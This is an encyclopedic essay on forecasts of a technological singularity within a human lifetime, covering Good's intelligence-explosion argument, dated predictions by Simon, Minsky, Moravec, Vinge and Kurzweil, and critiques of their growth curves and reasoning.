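# Forecasts of the technological singularity within one lifetime, and the reasons for doubting them

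## What the singularity means and what "within a lifetime" claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, though some expect enhanced human brains to. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors have predicted dates for it, usually a few decades ahead, soon enough that they or at least their readers might live to see it. Sceptics reply that many confident predictions have failed and that progress tends not to keep following the same curve. Judging between the forecasters and the sceptics requires knowing which event the date refers to and whose lifetime counts, but the forecasts often leave both vague.

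### Origin of the term

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function grows towards infinity and stops giving useful values. The best-known physical case is the centre of a black hole. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains the technological sense by analogy, as the point where technology accelerates "off the map".

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to human history, and the evidence is one sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date for the conversation or the singularity, and he did not mention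 thinking machines in that sentence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, tied the word to superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his opinion piece from the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which likened the coming transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) returned to Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

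According to Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in two books. Kurzweil's version is closer to von Neumann's and rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress grows exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that most later writers rely on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic one, runs as follows:

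1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

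The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. Step 4 needs more support. A machine that can design a somewhat better machine starts an explosion only if the improvements keep coming, and they may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off an average of 0.5 others, one initial improvement yields two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and the process dies out. At 0.9 the total is ten. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the process continues until physical limits or a shortage of resources stop it. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow at this step, but he did not estimate how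 many further improvements each one would set off.

The argument also assumes that somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine, so getting from human-level ability to ultraintelligence needs a separate argument. Good thought this step would be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he did not derive that figure.

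A reader could accept every premise of Chalmers's argument for a singularity and still expect nobody now alive to see one. He uses one premise for the step from human-level AI to greater-than-human AI, and another for the step from there to something far greater. He expects the process to finish "before too long", by which he means within centuries.

### Three schools and their dates

Yudkowsky sorted singularity talk into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

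*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have already lived through, while each advance in technology speeds up later ones. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. A date from this school is the year in which a curve crosses a chosen threshold.

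Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind. In its strong form, the school holds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as a person couldn't predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without playing as well as Deep Blue. This school dates the singularity to the arrival of the first smarter-than-human mind.

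The *intelligence explosion* school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that smarter minds make better technology, including technology that makes minds smarter. The strong claim is that this loop becomes self-sustaining and quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits, so the date to look for is when the loop becomes self-sustaining.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Nobody can make that description if the horizon is real, and if the explosion is real, progress will have departed from Moore's law long before then. Two forecasters who name the same year for the singularity may therefore agree on little else.

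Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) is more conciliatory, holding that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That is a fair description of the literature, but discontinuity is the weakest of the three. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in cosmic evolution. Chaisson could therefore agree that a forecast had come true in the predicted year and still deny that anything singular had happened. The forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* drew a similar disagreement. It declared that a slow singularity was already under way, and a commenter replied that there was no singularity at all.

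### Human-level AI, superintelligence and a transformed society

Much of the confusion goes away if each date carries the name of a milestone.

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Some surveys and forecasters define it as passing a test and others as doing every job, and stricter definitions lead to later forecasts. Superintelligence far exceeds the intelligence of the ablest humans in nearly every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. The transformation of society has no agreed measure. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, measures it by how long the world economy takes to double, which was about 900 years in the farming era and about 15 in the industrial era. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines could shorten this to a month or even a week.

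Forecasters differ in how many of these they date. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, which dates only the machine. Good gave a single date for the machine, the explosion and an "unimaginable" change in society. Kurzweil gives separate dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

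The time between the milestones is disputed. Vinge had little doubt that people could build greater-than-human intelligences shortly after human-equivalent ones. But he distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. A machine could reach weak superhumanity and stay there for some time.

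The later gap depends on the physical world. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops through which AI could speed its own progress: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because it only requires training new models. The production loop has the longest, because it requires building new factories. A software explosion could therefore be well advanced while the next chip plant is still under construction.

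### Proposed routes

Writers have proposed four main ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence:

- Artificial intelligence: engineers build software that matches human thinking and then exceeds it.
- Genetic enhancement: parents and doctors select or edit embryos so that later generations are more intelligent.
- Brain emulation, also called mind uploading: researchers scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, which they can then copy, speed up and modify.
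- Brain-computer interfaces: electronics link a living brain to computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman.

Vinge also thought that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Hutter thought physical and biological limits would probably prevent a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. Vinge based his date largely on the trend in computer hardware, so it is almost no guide to how long the biological route would take.

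### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Most forecast dates are based on a curve, and three shapes are common. In exponential growth, the quantity doubles in a fixed time, so it becomes enormous but is finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular day. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway to a ceiling, and then levels off.

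Hutter quotes an illustration of how hyperbolic growth could arise. In it, researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems of human ability take over the research, their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, even with infinitely many doublings. Hyperbolic growth is the only one of the three shapes with a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity, though he thinks the world could change vastly before growth reached those limits.

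The table shows an invented example in which all three quantities start at 1 and first double in about two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and each doubling of the hyperbolic curve takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | – |

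Nobody with ordinary, noisy measurements could tell the exponential curve from the logistic one during the first decade, but by year 30 they differ more than thirtyfold. In one old definition, the singularity is the steepest point of a curve that then slows. Yudkowsky rejected that definition because nothing interesting follows from it.

### Whose lifetime

Hutter attributed part of the enthusiasm for the singularity to a belief that people can build machines of human-level intelligence or beyond "within our life time". The phrase refers to when the machines will be built, and it doesn't specify whose lifetime is meant. It could naturally mean the years the forecaster has left, the years an adult alive today has left, or the whole life of a child born today.

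Suppose everyone lives to 85, and in 2026 a 60-year-old forecaster predicts human-level AI in 2045, superintelligence in 2050 and a transformed society in 2065. The dates are made up, and the table gives each person's age at each event.

| Person in 2026 | Reaches 85 in | Human-level AI (2045) | Superintelligence (2050) | Transformed society (2065) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, aged 60 | 2051 | 79 | 84 | no longer alive |
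| Adult, aged 30 | 2081 | 49 | 54 | 69 |
| Child born in 2026 | 2111 | 19 | 24 | 39 |

So a forecaster who says "I will live to see it" is right about the machines but wrong about the new society. If every date slipped by forty years, neither the forecaster nor the thirty-year-old would live to see any of it. The child would still see all of it, the last part at age 79, so the forecast would still be "within a lifetime".

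Unless a forecast names a calendar year, its deadline also moves each time someone repeats it. On the same assumption, a promise to a child born today ran to 2050 when made in 1965, and runs to 2111 when made in 2026. Some people drawn to these ideas also hope to extend the human lifespan indefinitely, and a forecaster who expects to live to 150 can place nearly any date within their own lifetime. A forecast may also claim only a probability. Good claimed only that his machine was more probable than not by the end of the twentieth century. If the forecaster in the example gives even odds for 2065, the thirty-year-old has an even chance of reaching 69 in a society that has not been transformed.

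## Dated forecasts from 1958 to 1998

The people who wrote the first AI programs also made the first dated forecasts, usually allowing ten to thirty years. Once those deadlines began to pass, the roboticist Hans Moravec and then Vinge based their dates on the growth of computer hardware instead.

### Simon and Newell

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the earliest AI programs. On 14 November 1957, Simon delivered their joint paper at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh, and the two published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years:

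- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

They added, without a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

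Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of Simon and Newell's reasoning. Until then, computers had solved well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but most of an executive's decisions are not well structured. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. Other researchers had programs that played fair checkers, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. Simon and Newell based their ten-year forecast on these examples and the speed of research, though Simon warned that the successes were "still very few".

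The chess prediction was the only one of the four with a clear result, and it failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who recalled laughing at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". Simon claimed in a 1994 interview that everything except the chess had come true, according to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). But the other three predictions are harder to score, because the words "important", "considerable" and "most" leave a judge a lot of freedom.

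Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965. In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of early forecasts and traced this one to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

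That doubt seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage determines who gets which job, and a worker can have it while being worse at everything. In Simon's example, computers are faster than people at both jobs, but they are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, so firms employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Langlois quotes two more forecasts from the same essay that are just as strong. Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years", and he said it would be surprising if computers did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade. He thought duplicating eyes, hands and legs would take longer. All these deadlines passed unmet, although Langlois finds that Simon's account of how people and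 machines would share work held up remarkably well.

### Good's changing date

Good gave at least four dates for machine intelligence, including his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the century. Muehlhauser found the others. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994, and the predicted wait grew from 20 years to 24.

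Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the most reasoning for his forecast. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the human form took only about a million of them, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. He estimated the total at about $500 million, with a factor of ten either way, based on a cortex of some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The neuron count supports the cost estimate, but nothing in the argument leads to his date of 1978, which he offered only "for what it is worth".

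Good also considered what would happen if machine intelligence had a limit. Machines below that limit would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without the inspiration of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in science would then be "specially bred men and women", who might find a way past the limit. He thought there was probably no limit, and he gave no date for the breeding programme.

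### Minsky and the disputed quotation

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher then aged 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before any had. The forecast is still open if "our" covers everyone alive in 1961, though a listener aged 20 that year turned 85 in 2026. In 1967 he made the bolder claim that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He cited as evidence that machines already played games, learned to play them, and dealt with abstract problems and ordinary-language expressions. If a generation is thirty years, this forecast had failed by the end of 1997.

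The forecast that critics most like to quote comes from a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). The article reported that Minsky expected a machine as intelligent overall as an average person in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers supposedly found this a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

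Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

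Minsky's own recollection is not very reliable either. He said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. The journalist John Horgan recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026) that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and to use a remark only if Minsky said it three times. Minsky may have said something like the quotation to Darrach, but it is poor evidence of what he believed.

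Others in the field were more doubtful. At a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

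### Moravec's retina calculation

Muehlhauser reports that the main collection of AI forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec, and all three extrapolate trends in computing power.

Moravec began from a disagreement with McCarthy, his adviser, who held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to give a computer simple stereoscopic vision and found his mainframe hopelessly slow even for that. He set out to measure how much computing a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the mature version, which relies on the retina because scientists understand that piece of nervous tissue unusually well:

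1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
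4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The remaining step is to extend the trend in the price of computing until a machine of that power becomes affordable. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his answers changed:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected |
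|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | switching operations in the brain | a million linked chips, with an Apollo-scale budget | in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | the same | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | in about 20 years |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
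| 1998, *Robot* | 100 trillion | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

He switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch alone multiplied the requirement by ten.

Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, and robots to have the full range of human abilities by 2040. Summaries of the two books often treat this as a delay in human-level AI from about 2010 to about 2040. The larger computing requirement explains only a little of the gap. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate a tenfold increase adds five years. He had also stopped expecting anyone to pay for an AI supercomputer. Researchers in AI and robotics had worked with 1-MIPS machines until about 1990, so the date that mattered to him was when they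 could afford the necessary power. Computing costs fell faster during the 1990s, which favored an earlier date.

Moravec offered Deep Blue as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because if the estimate were ten times lower or higher, the fraction would be about a third or a three-hundredth, and nobody knows enough about chess players to rule those out. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

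The bigger gap is software. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the pace researchers get faster machines, so he treated the arrival of the hardware as a good guide to when the ability would arrive. But that is a claim about how the field progressed in the past, and the retina calculation does not support it. He could count the instructions for detecting edges because good programs for that already existed, but nobody had a program for planning or for understanding a story. The software might also come long after the hardware. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* considers that case, in which the missing idea arrives when computing power is already cheap and plentiful, and progress is then abrupt.

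The calculation also omits training. It estimates the instructions per second needed to run an adult brain, but a person needs some twenty years of experience to become an adult. At 100 trillion instructions a second, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10²² instructions. If a program learned at a human pace, a laboratory whose computer only matched the brain would wait two decades to find out whether a single attempt had worked.

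Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In the late 1970s he expected supercomputers to reach a trillion operations a second within about twenty years, and by 1998 the best experimental ones managed a few trillion. By the early 2000s several had passed 10 trillion, his 1988 figure for the brain, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines had anything like human ability. Robotics researchers couldn't use them, and the self-navigating vehicles then being built by the company Seegrid had about the brainpower of a guppy on Moravec's scale.

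### Vinge's range and its conditions

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, citing *Mind Children* for the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep the deadline from moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

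His four routes were AI, computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve, he thought, might carry a million bits a second but would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

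Vinge wrote only one line about the biological route. He came closest to developing it when he proposed connecting the growing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures, and he expected no success in the first years. His dates apply only to the other three routes.

Vinge was more careful about software than Moravec. He thought writing it would probably involve many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

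He also described how the singularity might never come. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot really think, or the brain might be far more powerful than Moravec supposed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, but others suspected that single neurons do a great deal of computing, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computers improved a hundredfold per decade, they would close the first gap in 15 years, by 2007, and the second in 50 years, by 2042.

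If the singularity were not going to happen, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because the design work would become too complex for people to manage or automate. People would have very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age, but no machine would wake up. Computers kept improving long after then, which counts against this scenario. He thought a political halt was impossible, since any country that banned the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

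### Which forecasts failed

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | computer chess champion | 1967 | failed; happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | machines able to do any human work | 1980 | failed |
| Good, 1962 | intelligence explosion | 1978 | failed |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | about 1997 | failed |
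| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | failed, if he said it |
| Moravec, 1988 | supercomputer as powerful as the brain | 2010 | right about hardware, without the ability |
| Moravec, 1998 | the same power for $1,000 | about 2030 | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |

Good's 1965 forecast should be judged less harshly because he stated a probability, and someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, so only his wider range could still prove correct. That may also be difficult to judge, because he specified no test. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't count that as the singularity.

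## Kurzweil's argument for 2029 and 2045

Moravec and Vinge based their dates on the falling price of computing. Kurzweil argues that this trend is one case of a law that covers all technology. In 1989 he said only that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he gave 2045 as the date of the singularity.

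The two dates refer to different events. In the 2005 book, human-level AI means a computer that passes the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil making a stronger claim for 2029, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

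### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses. Engineers, for example, use one generation of computers to design the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

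Kurzweil accepts that no single method can improve for ever. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows a logistic curve. When it stalls, another takes over and the overall trend continues. His main evidence is a plot of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by about 2000. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

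The plot is good evidence that the end of one chip-making technique need not end the trend. It doesn't show that a successor must be ready each time one technique ends. Kurzweil's claim that the law holds for "any true evolutionary process" also goes far beyond computers.

He also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, which gives an exponential. If total spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and its solution is a double exponential. (The general formula he prints for this case is a slip: its exponent grows only with the square of time. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

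The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge late as it did early on. If the easy discoveries come first, knowledge might instead grow with the square root of computing power. With constant spending, W would then grow as the square of time rather than exponentially.

### One brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In the 2005 book he uses 10¹⁶ instead.

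For the price trend, he fits this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023, which matches Kurzweil's date of "around the year 2023". It also reproduces his date of 2049 for when $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion human brains. The table repeats the calculation assuming the brain estimate is a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low, rounding the years down as he does.

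| True capacity of one brain (calculations per second) | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 2014 | 2042 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2049 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2055 |

Kurzweil is right that even large mistakes about the brain matter little, provided the price trend holds. A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, and each doubling takes about a year on his curve, so a thousandfold error moves the first date by only about nine years.

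The date is much more sensitive to the speed of the trend. Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, so matching one brain takes 23 more doublings. These end in 2023 if each takes one year, or in 2046 if each takes two, the pace he reports for 1950 to 1966. At the slower pace, a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the date by twenty years. Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 on, computers would do brain-like calculations at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary ones. By his own reckoning, that assumption brings the date forward by about six years.

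### From hardware to 2029

Kurzweil's date of 2029 comes from his forecast for software. In the 2005 book, he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and allowed a few more years for a computer to pass the Turing test. He expected the hardware sooner, with supercomputers matching the brain by 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer matching it by 2020.

He expected to get the software mainly by copying the brain's design. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought they would understand all of them in detail within two decades. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) adds that the design must be fairly simple, because the genome that contains it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

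The argument about software is the weakest part of the calculation. The size of the genome may limit how much there is to discover, but it doesn't show how long the discovery will take. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, points out that Kurzweil shows understanding of software growing "fast" without measuring it in years or comparing it with hardware. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the forecast in 2011. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book.

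Kurzweil could still be right about the year even if his reason is wrong. His date requires only that adequate software come from some source by the late 2020s, and he said that the brain was not the only possible source.

### Why 2045

For the singularity, Kurzweil compares all the new computing power that industry makes in a year with all human brains together. AI Impacts reconstructs the steps:

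1. By the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world then spends at least $10¹² a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, a figure that Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, treats as practically fixed.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's new machines then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
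5. Machines also have advantages in accuracy and can always run at their peak, so this expansion of intelligence is profound enough to count as the singularity.

Kurzweil does not derive the factor of a billion. He says the early 2030s will not be the singularity because the expansion will not yet be profound enough, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching the whole human race would fail to transform society when exceeding it a billionfold would. If machines match the human race in 2032 and exceed it a billionfold in 2045, a threshold of one human race puts the singularity in 2032, a thousand puts it in 2036, and a million puts it in about 2041.

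The growth between those steps is also fast, since a billionfold gain in thirteen years means a doubling every five months. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, the doubling time in the late 2030s is about nine months, and $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ until 2048. The later book reaches that level sooner because it uses a steeper growth curve.

Kurzweil expects such speed because machines that can do engineering will redesign themselves. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI also applies to it. If machines take over the research in 2029, the change could come much sooner than 2045, or much later.

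### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

The 2005 book describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, each with a different role in Kurzweil's argument. By robotics he mainly means human-level AI.

Kurzweil sees genetics mainly as a way to keep people alive, and his chapter on it covers gene therapy, cell therapies, cancer, heart disease and the reversal of ageing. He expects it to do little to raise intelligence, because every living thing must build itself from proteins and a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion neural connections. He writes that people can already alter their biology through biotechnology, but far more slowly and less extensively than a machine could rewrite its own program.

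Nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule, connects the other two. Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots measured in thousandths of a millimetre, to travel through the bloodstream and finish the repairs biotechnology leaves undone. They would also interact with neurons to create virtual reality from inside the nervous system, so people would merge with the machines instead of falling behind them. At a 2009 conference covered by The New Atlantis (2009), he said that these three technologies "will save us" if everything else is going wrong.

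Only nanotechnology and robotics affect his dates. Nanotube circuits are among his candidates to continue the price curve after flat chips reach their limit, and robotics includes AI, whose arrival he is trying to date. Progress in genetic medicine would help more of his readers live until 2045, but his calculation would give the same date without it.

### Whether the singularity is always near

A chart early in the 2005 book, called "Countdown to Singularity", plots how many years ago each milestone happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next one on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The origin of life came two billion years before complex cells, and the personal computer came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

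In *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about machine intelligence, noted that Kurzweil's trend line stopped about thirty years before he wrote. Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. He asked what had happened to them, because forty more years meant a lot to him at 46.

Kevin Kelly generalized the complaint in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that such a chart would show the singularity arriving at whatever time it was drawn, so someone drawing it in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was due in 1800.

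The chart's own data support Kelly's claim. The physicist Theodore Modis collected much of that data, and his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) reduces it to 28 milestones. From the invention of writing onwards, the time between each milestone and the next was 41% to 90% of the earlier milestone's age in 2000. Someone in 1800, using the same list up to the Industrial Revolution, would have found a range of 45% to 93%. The difference between these ranges would be too small to see on a chart that covers billions of years.

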